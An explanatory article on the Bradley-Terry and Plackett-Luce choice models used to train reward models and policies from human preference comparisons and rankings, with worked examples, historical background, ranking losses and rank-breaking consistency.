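# Plackett-Luce and other ranking models in learning from preference comparisons

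## Why does learning from comparisons need a model of choice?

Learning from preference comparisons is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write a formula for a good output but people can tell which of two outputs is better. It is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rank outputs, a learner turns their judgements into scores, and further training steers the system towards outputs that score well. Turning judgements into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. A choice model makes that assumption precise by giving the probability of each possible choice or ranking from a set of options. The usual choice model for pairs is Bradley-Terry. Plackett-Luce extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining option.

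### From judgements to a trained policy

A piece of preference data consists of a prompt, two or more responses to it, and a person's choice or ranking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't show whether that was because of the name or the caution, or whether the choice was close.

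Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a network that scores each response to a prompt with a single number. This network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the language model being trained, to produce responses with higher scores. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

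A reward model has to return a number for each response, but annotators only compare responses. A model of choice connects the two by turning scores into the probability that one response is preferred to another. It can therefore accommodate reversals, where two annotators disagree about the same pair or one annotator judges it differently at another time, and it can use their frequency as evidence of how far apart the two responses are. Such reversals are ordinary, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that decision makers do choose differently in the same situation. If the response with the higher score always had to win, no scores would fit data that contained a reversal. Even without reversals, that rule would yield only an order, and any set of numbers in the right order would fit equally well.

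### The Bradley-Terry probability and its loss

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry model sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An option's worth is the exponential of its score, so A's chance of winning is its worth divided by the sum of both worths. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%.

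Maximum likelihood turns this formula into a training loss. The method looks for the scores that make the observed judgements most probable. If the judgements are independent of one another given the scores, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each comparison then contributes

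loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the chosen response has a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.70. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a training step changes the gap. It equals the probability the model assigned to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the scores change most when the annotator makes a choice the model rated as unlikely.

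If ten annotators judge one pair and nine choose A, the total loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.9, at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. With a single judgement the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap grows. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the classical condition for finite estimates, which is that however one splits the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten something in the other. A prompt with one pair and one label cannot meet this condition. Its scores stay finite because all prompts share the same network weights and because training is short. Lambert reports that developers most commonly pass through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

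Those shared weights also distinguish a reward model from older uses of Bradley-Terry, such as rating chess players, where every item has its own free parameter. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as one function of prompt and response, so it can score responses that no annotator has seen.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102.0 and 100.5, but the gap is still 1.5, the probability still 0.82 and the loss still 0.20. Both worths grow by a factor of exp(100), which cancels when we divide one worth by the sum of both. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts can't show whether a response that scores 5 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. Developers set the level of the scores by convention.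 *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions the practice of normalising rewards to average zero.

### How noise produces a curve

Nothing so far explains why the curve should be logistic. Random utility models offer one explanation. In such a model each option has a utility with a fixed part u and a random part ε, and the person chooses the option whose total is highest at that moment. A wins when

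u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B), or equivalently ε(B) − ε(A) < u(A) − u(B).

The probability that A wins is thus the probability that the difference between two noise terms falls below the utility gap. The link function gives this probability for each utility gap. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the link function as the cumulative distribution of the noise difference and leaves that distribution unspecified.

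Most work specifies the noise distribution. Gaussian noise yields the normal curve and the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Gumbel noise, whose distribution is a bell with a long right tail, yields the logistic curve and Bradley-Terry, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread follows a logistic distribution. Hamilton and colleagues relay a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh about when each might arise. If a sensation is the average of a large number of small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, and if it is their maximum, the limit is often the Gumbel. This argument is about sensation and offers little guidance about annotators who read two long answers. Pairwise data can't identify the noise distribution either, since Weibull, Fréchet and exponential distributions of perceived strength lead to the same Bradley-Terry formula.

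Papers also differ on what the noise represents, though the formula is the same under either interpretation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a utility function and adds Gumbel noise to it, so a 70% preference means that one person would choose that response 70% of the time. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, the noise captures differences between individuals' valuations around a common mean, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) likewise draws its choices from a population of agents. Under this interpretation, a 70% preference could come from a population in which 70% of people always choose one response and 30% always choose the other.

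If the noise has scale τ, the preference probability is σ(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in utility, so the fit recovers utilities divided by τ. Doubling the noise scale therefore halves the gaps between fitted scores.

These ideas are older than language models, and Hamilton and colleagues trace much of their history. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled comparisons of two stimuli by assuming that people perceive the strength of each with Gaussian error and choose the one that seems stronger. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the Bradley-Terry formula in a 1929 paper on rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice from sets of any size, under which the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. Daniel McFadden's 1974 paper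 developed the random utility version for economics, where it was used to study questions such as how people travel around cities. The ranking model is named after Luce and Robin Plackett, who published an analysis of permutations in 1975.

### An answer that comes from the model

Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 90%, and nobody has compared A with C. The data are compatible with any rate of A beating C, including one where C usually wins. To predict a specific rate, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions that determines which of the many explanations of the same data it selects.

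Under Bradley-Terry, 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.20. The two gaps add up to 4.39, and σ(4.39) is 98.8%, or odds of 81 to 1, which is also the product of the two 9-to-1 odds. Under the normal curve, 90% corresponds to a gap of 1.28 standard deviations of the noise difference. Two such gaps make 2.56, which gives about 99.5%, or odds of roughly 190 to 1. Both models reproduce the two observed frequencies exactly, but their predictions of how often C would win differ by more than a factor of two, and no comparison in the dataset can show which is right.

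The ratio of 81 to 1 can also be derived without curves. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the argument to Jech, who in 1983 considered comparing two teams only through a third. He counted a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, which happens 81% of the time with the figures above. He counted a win for C if B beats A and C beats B, which happens 1% of the time, and reserved judgement in the remaining 18% of cases. The ratio of A's wins to C's is therefore 81 to 1. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". Their caution seems right, because the argument assumes that a contest through B can fairly replace a direct one, and a direct comparison of A and C might depend on a quality that neither comparison with B brought out.

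The gap between what people observed and what the model fills in grows quickly with the number of options. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n options, but a Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters, by Fang and colleagues' count. For ten responses, the model derives all 45 pairwise probabilities from nine free scores. Having so few parameters makes it possible to learn from sparse comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted logistic and normal models are usually very similar in practice. The example above shows them at an extreme, where one option is far stronger than the other.

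### From scores to behaviour

The difference between 98.8% and 99.5% matters because the final training step uses the size of the scores, not just their order. This step maximises average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this step. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and a policy that drifts too far can exploit the reward model's errors.

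This problem has an exact solution, the KL-regularised policy:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The policy's probability for a response y is the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z. Z is the sum of that product over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, so training only approximates the solution. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so it again has no effect on the policy.

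Gaps are another matter. Take three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, let them be the only ones possible, and set β to 1:

| Response | Policy with scores 2, 1, 0 | Policy with scores 4, 1, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 66.5% | 93.6% |
| B | 24.5% | 4.7% |
| C | 9.0% | 1.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the policy in the right-hand column almost always produces A. Doubling every reward gap has the same effect as halving β. In the 90%/90% example, nobody compared A with C, so how much more often the policy produces A than C depends on the Bradley-Terry reward model's assumption about that comparison. With equal reference probabilities, the policy produces A 81 times as often as C when β is 1, and 81 squared, or 6,561, times as often when β is 0.5.

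Zeng and colleagues present the same formula as a choice model in its own right, describing a decision maker who maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a default. When β is 1 and the reference probabilities are equal, the policy picks each response with probability proportional to its worth, which is Luce's rule applied to every response the model could write.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

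r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry probability for two responses to one prompt, and the term with Z, which depends on the prompt alone, cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Its loss still contains the Bradley-Terry choice model, whose assumptions now affect the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings that uses Plackett-Luce instead.

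## What does the Plackett-Luce model assume about a ranking?

Under Plackett-Luce, the probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of the successive choices that make it up. Write w(i) for the worth of option i. For a ranking with y₁ first, y₂ second and yₙ last,

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yₙ) = w(y₁)/[w(y₁) + … + w(yₙ)] × w(y₂)/[w(y₂) + … + w(yₙ)] × … × w(yₙ₋₁)/[w(yₙ₋₁) + w(yₙ)].

Each factor stands for one choice. The numerator is the worth of the option the person picks, and the denominator is the sum of the worths of all the options still available. The last option has no factor because no alternatives remain, so a ranking of n options amounts to n − 1 choices. With two options, the single factor is the Bradley-Terry probability. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also gives the model's other name, the exploded logit.

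Suppose three responses A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1, which correspond to scores of 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The formula then gives:

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | 3/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ACB | 3/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| BAC | 2/6 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| BCA | 2/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| CAB | 1/6 | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| CBA | 1/6 | 2/5 | 1/15 |

The ranking from highest to lowest worth is the most likely one, but its probability is only 1/3, and the reverse ranking has probability 1/15. As with pairs, multiplying all the worths by the same factor doesn't change the probabilities, which *Preselection Bandits* (2019) points out for rankings. Two free numbers therefore determine the probabilities of all six rankings.

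### Luce's axiom

Luce's starting point was the single choice, not the ranking. Let P(i | S) be the probability that a person picks i from the set S. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) states his axiom formally: for any two sets S and T that both contain i and j,

P(i | S) / P(j | S) = P(i | T) / P(j | T).

This is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Other options can take choices away from i and j, but they must take them in proportion.

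The worths follow from the axiom. Suppose people who see all three responses pick A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time, so the ratio of A to B is 3 to 2. If C is removed, the axiom keeps that ratio the same, and the two probabilities must add up to one, so they are 3/5 and 2/5. In general, each option's worth can be its share of choices from the full set, and its probability in a smaller set is its worth divided by the sum of the worths in that set. According to Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Luce proved that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when such worths exist. The result assumes that no choice probability is zero or one.

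To get from choices to rankings, the model also assumes that a person who has put A first then chooses between B and C as if A had never been there. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, describes this as ranking by a series of independent choices and notes that the assumption is sometimes called decomposition. It would fail if the first choice carried information about the second. For example, an annotator who puts a terse answer first may like terse answers, and would then be more likely than the average annotator to put another terse answer second.

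### Plackett's selection procedure

Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a distribution directly over the r! possible orders of r objects, with up to r! − 1 parameters, and applied his results to voting data, among other things. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a model that let each order have its own probability would need 3,628,799 parameters. The Plackett-Luce model has nine, because it uses the same worths at every stage.

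You can carry out the procedure by hand with a bag holding three tickets marked A, two marked B and one marked C. You draw a ticket, write down its letter, remove any other tickets with that letter, and draw again. A comes first with probability 3/6. If it does, two B tickets and one C ticket remain, so B comes second with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, as in the table.

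The probability that A finishes above B is the same whether or not C is in the bag. With C included, A finishes above B in the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10 add up to 3/5. Without C, A comes out ahead of B with probability 3/(3 + 2), which is also 3/5. The two match because drawing C only delays the first A or B. For this reason, as *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) observes, a learner can treat a ranked subset the same way whether a person ranked it directly or ranked everything and someone then deleted the rest.

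IIA requires more than this agreement between rankings and their parts. Suppose people assign a random number to each option and then sort by it. Deleting C doesn't change the numbers for A and B, so A finishes above B at the same rate, whatever the distribution of the numbers. IIA also requires that if people pick A and B in the ratio 3 to 2 when they see only those two, they pick them as the best of three in the same ratio. Most ways of generating the numbers don't meet this requirement.

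### Gumbel noise and a race between clocks

One method that does have this property is to add independent Gumbel noise to each score and sort the results from highest to lowest. For an option with score s, the probability that its noisy score falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − s))). The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than the 1.10 gap between the scores of A and C and helps explain why C still comes first one time in six.

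A change of variable makes it easier to see why sorting reproduces the Plackett-Luce formula. If each noisy score X is turned into a time T = exp(−X), higher scores become earlier times, so the order is the same. T is later than t exactly when X is below −log t, which has probability exp(−w·t), where w = exp(s) is the option's worth. T therefore has the distribution of the ringing time of an exponential clock, which has the same chance of ringing in the next instant however long it has been running. If the worths are rates per hour, A's clock rings after 20 minutes on average, B's after 30 and C's after 60.

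A comes first if its clock rings at some time t while the other two are still silent. Summing over all t gives

∫ 3e^(−3t) · e^(−2t) · e^(−t) dt = 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 1/2.

Yellott proves the result for first choices this way and credits it to Holman and Marley. The rest of the ranking follows because the clocks are memoryless. When A rings, the remaining waits for B and C have the same distributions as at the start, so B rings before C with probability 2/3.

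The bag description suggests that an annotator makes a fresh random choice at every stage, while the noise description suggests that the annotator forms one impression of each response and then sorts the responses by those impressions. Both accounts give the same probability to every ranking, so ranking data cannot distinguish them. With most other noise distributions, the two accounts would give different probabilities to some rankings.

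### Yellott's theorem

Yellott's 1977 paper identifies which noise distributions lead to Luce's rule. The theorem covers random utility models whose noise terms are independent and identically distributed, and where the difference between two noise terms has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function over the whole real line.

If such a model can match Luce's rule for any worths, in every choice from three or more options and from all their subsets, then its noise must be Gumbel. The noise can have any centre and spread, because shifting or stretching all the utilities together doesn't change their order.

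The theorem needs three options because a choice between two depends only on the difference between their noise terms. Yellott cites Adams and Messick's finding that Luce's rule for pairs requires this difference to have a logistic distribution, but several noise distributions satisfy that requirement, including the Gumbel with its sign reversed and an example Laha constructed in 1964. A choice among three options depends on two differences, both of which contain the winning option's noise. The joint distribution of these differences is enough to identify the noise as Gumbel.

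Yellott conjectured that three options are enough to tell any two noise distributions apart, not just to identify Gumbel noise. In a later note, Yellott gave a counterexample and withdrew the conjecture, but the result for Gumbel noise stands.

The theorem also requires the noise to be independent across options. If an annotator's good mood adds the same random amount to the utility of every response, it changes none of the choices. Gumbel noise plus a shared term with any distribution therefore also gives Luce's rule, though the total noise is no longer Gumbel. The theorem doesn't cover the exponential clocks for a different reason: an option's worth sets the rate of its clock, which rescales the waiting time instead of adding a constant to it.

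Yellott also gives a reason to want Gumbel noise. If someone chooses from a tray with one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, it seems reasonable that their chance of choosing coffee should stay the same when the tray holds k identical servings of each drink. Within the class of models above, this holds for every k only if the noise is Gumbel. The highest of k Gumbel terms is also a Gumbel term, shifted up by log k, and all three drinks get the same shift, so the odds don't change. If the noise had an upper limit instead, the highest noise term for each drink would approach that limit as k grew, and people would end up always choosing the drink with the highest fixed utility.

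This premise is appealing only because the tray has extra copies of everything. Under Luce's rule, adding copies of the coffee alone raises coffee's share, and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails most plainly when the options include near copies of one response.

### A ranking read from the bottom

The probability of a ranking under the Plackett-Luce model depends on whether a person starts with the best response or the worst. This isn't obvious from the formula, but the 3-2-1 example shows it.

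C comes last in ABC and BAC, which together have probability 7/12. B comes last with probability 4/15 and A with probability 3/20, so the probabilities of C, B and A coming last are in the ratio 35 to 16 to 9. A Plackett-Luce model that uses these numbers as worths for being bad, and picks the worst response first and then the worse of the remaining two, gives ABC a probability of 35/60 × 16/25, or 0.373, while the true value is 0.333.

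The mismatch arises because choices of the worst item violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). B loses to A 60% of the time when only those two are compared. B finishes last 16 times for every 9 times A does, which would imply a figure of 64%. Among rankings with C last, B is below A 57% (4/7) of the time. In a worst-first Plackett-Luce model, all three figures would be equal.

A different choice of worths repairs the pairs. If the worth for being bad is one divided by the worth for being good, the three responses get 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and the worst-first model then reproduces every pairwise probability exactly. It still gets the rankings wrong:

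| Ranking | Best first, worths 3, 2, 1 | Worst first, fitted to last places | Worst first, reciprocal worths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | 0.333 | 0.373 | 0.327 |
| ACB | 0.167 | 0.212 | 0.205 |
| BAC | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| BCA | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.121 |
| CAB | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| CBA | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.061 |

No other worths would make the two models agree on both pairs and rankings of three. Yellott presents Block and Marschak's proof, which extends an earlier result of Luce's. To agree on pairs, the worst-first model must use reciprocal worths. To agree on a ranking of three as well, the square of the middle option's worth must equal the product of the other two. For ABC that would require 2² = 3 × 1, which is nearly true, so the reciprocal model comes close for that ranking. But the condition must hold with each option in the middle, which is possible only if all three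 worths are equal.

Yellott traces the result to the shape of the noise. Picking the lowest noisy score is the same as reversing the sign of every score and picking the highest. Gumbel noise is asymmetric, so reversing the sign gives a different distribution, and by the 1977 theorem that distribution can't produce Luce's rule. With symmetric noise, such as normal noise, a ranking has the same probability in either direction.

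If annotators in fact begin by throwing out the worst answer, the model is misspecified, but for three responses the error is small. Yellott found by computer search that with three options and reciprocal worths, the gap is never more than 0.05, and he thought it would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That seems too pessimistic. The largest gap in the example is 0.038, and by a rough calculation several hundred rankings of the same three responses would be enough to detect it, though a single ranking per prompt would not.

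### The model's commitments and the data that can test them

A learner that uses Plackett-Luce takes on five commitments, and a dataset of pairs can test only some of them.

| Commitment | In the 3-2-1 example | Data that could contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One number per option | Two free numbers fix all three pairwise rates | Pairs among three options |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C | Pairs among three options |
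| IIA | A and B are in the ratio 3 to 2 with or without C | First choices from sets of different sizes |
| Equal and independent noise | Impressions of A, B and C vary by the same amount and separately | Sometimes pairs, sometimes only larger sets |
| Selection from the top down | B beats C two times in three once A is gone | Rankings of three or more options |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least 1/2, then A beats C with probability at least as high as the larger of the two. In the example, those two probabilities are 3/5 and 2/3, and A beats C with probability 3/4. The condition rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Thurstone's model with normal noise satisfies it too, as does any model in which the probability of winning is a single increasing function of the score gap.

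Plackett-Luce makes a more exact prediction than that, because its odds multiply as Bradley-Terry's do. In the example they multiply to 3 to 1, or 75.0%, whereas normal noise would predict 75.3%. Distinguishing the two predictions would take tens of thousands of comparisons of A with C.

Unequal noise can show up in pairwise comparisons. Suppose A, B and C have fixed utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and people's impressions of them vary with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time, whereas strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92%. Noise that all the options share, such as the annotator's mood, cannot be detected in any data, but noise that only two of them share changes how often one beats the other.

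Pairwise comparisons can refute IIA but can't establish it. If the pairwise odds don't multiply, no set of worths fits and IIA is false. Even if they do multiply, people may still violate IIA when choosing among three responses. For example, Gumbel noise with its sign reversed fits Bradley-Terry perfectly for every pair but violates IIA once a third option is available. Pairwise comparisons also can't show whether people rank from the top down, because the best-first model and the worst-first model with reciprocal worths give the same pairwise probabilities.

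With three options, we can calculate the probability of a ranking from first choices alone if people sort by a single impression of each option. B finishes above C in ABC, BAC and BCA, and B comes first in the last two. The probability of ABC is therefore the rate at which people choose B over C minus the rate at which they pick B first from all three. In the example, this gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, as expected.

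With four options this no longer works in general. Yellott constructs a case in which people choose each option in a subset equally often, whatever the subset, although 12 of the 24 possible rankings are more likely than the other 12. A Plackett-Luce model with equal worths fits these choices perfectly but wrongly gives each ranking a probability of 1/24. Only someone who had collected full rankings could detect the error.

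## How is a reward model trained on rankings?

The training loss for a ranking of K responses is commonly based on the probability of the whole ranking, the probability of its first choice alone, or the probabilities of all the pairwise comparisons it implies. In the formulas below, r₁ is the score of the first-place response and r_K is the score of the last-place response.

The full Plackett-Luce loss is minus the logarithm of the ranking's probability, with one term for each choice:

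loss = Σₖ ( log[exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)] − rₖ ), for k from 1 to K − 1.

Researchers in learning to rank, a field that studies problems such as ordering search results, call it ListMLE.

The top-choice loss keeps only the first of these terms:

loss = log[exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)] − r₁.

This is a single softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The order of the responses below first place does not affect it.

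The all-pairs loss adds up the Bradley-Terry losses for every pair in the ranking:

loss = −Σ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs with i ranked above j.

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce, top-choice and all-pairs losses all equal the Bradley-Terry loss, but with three they differ. If A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1 and an annotator ranks them ABC, the ranking's probability is 1/3, for a Plackett-Luce loss of 1.10. The first choice has probability 1/2, for a top-choice loss of 0.69. The pairwise probabilities are 3/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which multiply to 0.30, for an all-pairs loss of 1.20. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses as two ways to extend pairwise reward modelling to lists. Both need the same K scores, and the network can compute each score once, so the amount of computation gives little reason to prefer either.

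### The first step from equal scores

Suppose training starts with equal scores for A, B and C, and the annotator's ranking is ABC. For each choice, a gradient step raises the chosen option's score in proportion to one minus its predicted probability. It lowers the score of every other available option in proportion to that option's probability. At the first choice, each response has probability 1/3, so the scores move by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). At the second, B and C each have probability 1/2, which adds (0, 1/2, −1/2).

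| Loss | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Plackett-Luce | 2/3 | 1/6 | −5/6 |
| Top choice | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| All pairs | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The all-pairs loss widens the gap between A and B as much as the gap between B and C. The Plackett-Luce loss widens the gap between B and C twice as much as the gap between A and B. C is passed over in both choices, and the second choice lowers its score more because C had a higher probability of being chosen there. The top-choice loss lowers the scores of B and C by the same amount, so they stay equal.

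The imbalance grows with longer rankings. With nine responses that start from equal scores, the first Plackett-Luce step widens the gap between eighth and ninth place eight times as much as the gap between first and second. The all-pairs loss widens all the gaps between neighbours equally. Plackett-Luce therefore separates the bottom of the list first, even though its first factor compares the top response with all the others.

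Some of these differences remain after training. Suppose two annotators rank the same three responses in opposite orders, ABC and CBA, and the scores can take any values. Each response wins once and loses once against every other, so the all-pairs loss makes the scores equal. The Plackett-Luce loss gives B the highest worth, about 1.41 times that of A or C, because neither annotator ranked B last. The top-choice loss gives B the lowest score, which falls without limit, because neither annotator ranked B first.

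### InstructGPT's ranking procedure

For example, OpenAI used the all-pairs loss to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which was faster than comparing one pair at a time. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts.

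The developers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could update the network on the same text eight times. The developers then grouped all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element. The network scored each response once, the overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved.

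They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Lambert explains that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate training. A ranking of nine responses has six times as many pairs as a ranking of four. For three responses, the division shrinks the first step from (1, 0, −1) to (1/3, 0, −1/3) without changing its direction.

Keeping the pairs from each ranking together solved a problem with repeated updates, but the loss still multiplied their probabilities as if the pairs were independent judgements.

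### Which pairs recover the true worths?

Rank-breaking means splitting a ranking into pairwise comparisons and fitting the model to each as a separate observation. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. If annotators instead judged each pair independently under a Bradley-Terry model, with worths of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, their answers would form a cycle 20% of the time. Nine responses form 36 pairs, which can be judged in about 69 billion ways, but only 362,880 of these correspond to rankings.

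This dependence alone doesn't bias the fitted scores. In rankings that follow Plackett-Luce, any item A finishes above any other item B exactly as often as Bradley-Terry predicts, so the all-pairs loss has an average gradient of zero at the true worths. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) makes the same point, that one can treat the pairs as Bradley-Terry data, although doing so ignores the dependence among them.

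Treating pairs from the same ranking as independent makes the error estimates too small. For three equally good responses, a direct calculation shows that the variance of the fitted scores is one third larger than the formula for independent pairs gives. Counting 36 pairs as 36 independent observations therefore overstates the precision of the scores.

Some choices of pairs make the estimator inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge on the true worths as rankings accumulate, even if Plackett-Luce describes the annotators. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proposed breaking as a faster way to fit Plackett-Luce to full rankings and identified classes of consistent and inconsistent breakings. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, restate the resulting rule. If a breaking compares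 the response in some place with any response below it, it must compare it with all the responses below it and give those comparisons equal weight. The weight can differ from one place to another. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves a version of this condition that is necessary and sufficient.

The example with worths 3, 2 and 1 shows what happens with unlimited rankings of three responses:

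| Pairs kept from each ranking | Fitted worths of A, B and C | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 3, 2, 1 | Yes |
| First place with each of the others | 3, 2, 1 | Yes |
| Second place with third | 3, 2, 1 | Yes |
| Neighbours: first with second, second with third | 2.3, 1.7, 1 | No |
| First place with last | 5, 2.5, 1 | No |

Comparing the winner with every other response works because of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If A comes first half the time and B a third of the time, these comparisons produce "A over B" and "B over A" in the ratio 3 to 2, the ratio of their worths. The same reasoning applies to each later choice among the remaining responses.

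If only the first and last places are kept, whether a pair is included depends on the choices made after the first. The ranking ABC has probability 1/3 and CBA has probability 1/15, so A appears to beat C by 5 to 1, when the true ratio is 3 to 1. Keeping only neighbouring places understates the ratio instead. Two responses are more likely to finish next to each other when noise has brought the annotator's impressions of them close together, so the retained comparisons are closer than average.

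If a developer keeps only the best and worst response from each ranking to get a clean contrast, and annotators follow Plackett-Luce, the reward model will exaggerate the reward gaps, and more data won't correct this. With β at 1 and equal reference probabilities, the KL-regularised policy would produce A five times as often as C instead of three times.

### Partial rankings

Annotators can't always put every response in order. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent et al., 2026) gives the example of two captions for a picture of an empty table, one mentioning a bowl of fruit and the other a pitcher of water. Both are wrong, and it isn't clear which is better, so requiring an order would add noise to the data.

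Plackett-Luce handles some partial rankings easily. If an annotator picks the best two of nine responses in order and leaves the rest unranked, the likelihood is the product of the first two factors, with nine responses in the first denominator and eight in the second. If the annotator reads and ranks only four of the nine, the likelihood includes only those four. The top-choice loss is the case where the annotator names only a winner. This loss relies on IIA to relate choices from large sets to choices from small ones, which is risky when the set contains near copies.

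Missing information at the top of the ranking is harder to handle. If annotators mark only the worst of three responses, the learner has to add up the probabilities of all the rankings consistent with that choice. If C is the worst, those rankings are ABC and BAC. Khetan and Oh note that when the annotator identifies the response in place p, the number of rankings in the sum grows like (p − 1)!, which is 362,880 for tenth place.

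Rank-breaking avoids the sum, but using every known pair no longer gives consistent estimates. A report that C is worst yields the pairs "A over C" and "B over C". In the example, C, B and A finish last in the ratio 35 to 16 to 9, so the fitted worths of A, B and C approach 3.9, 2.2 and 1. The all-pairs method is consistent for complete rankings because it compares every response with everything below it, but a report that C is worst leaves out the comparison between A and B.

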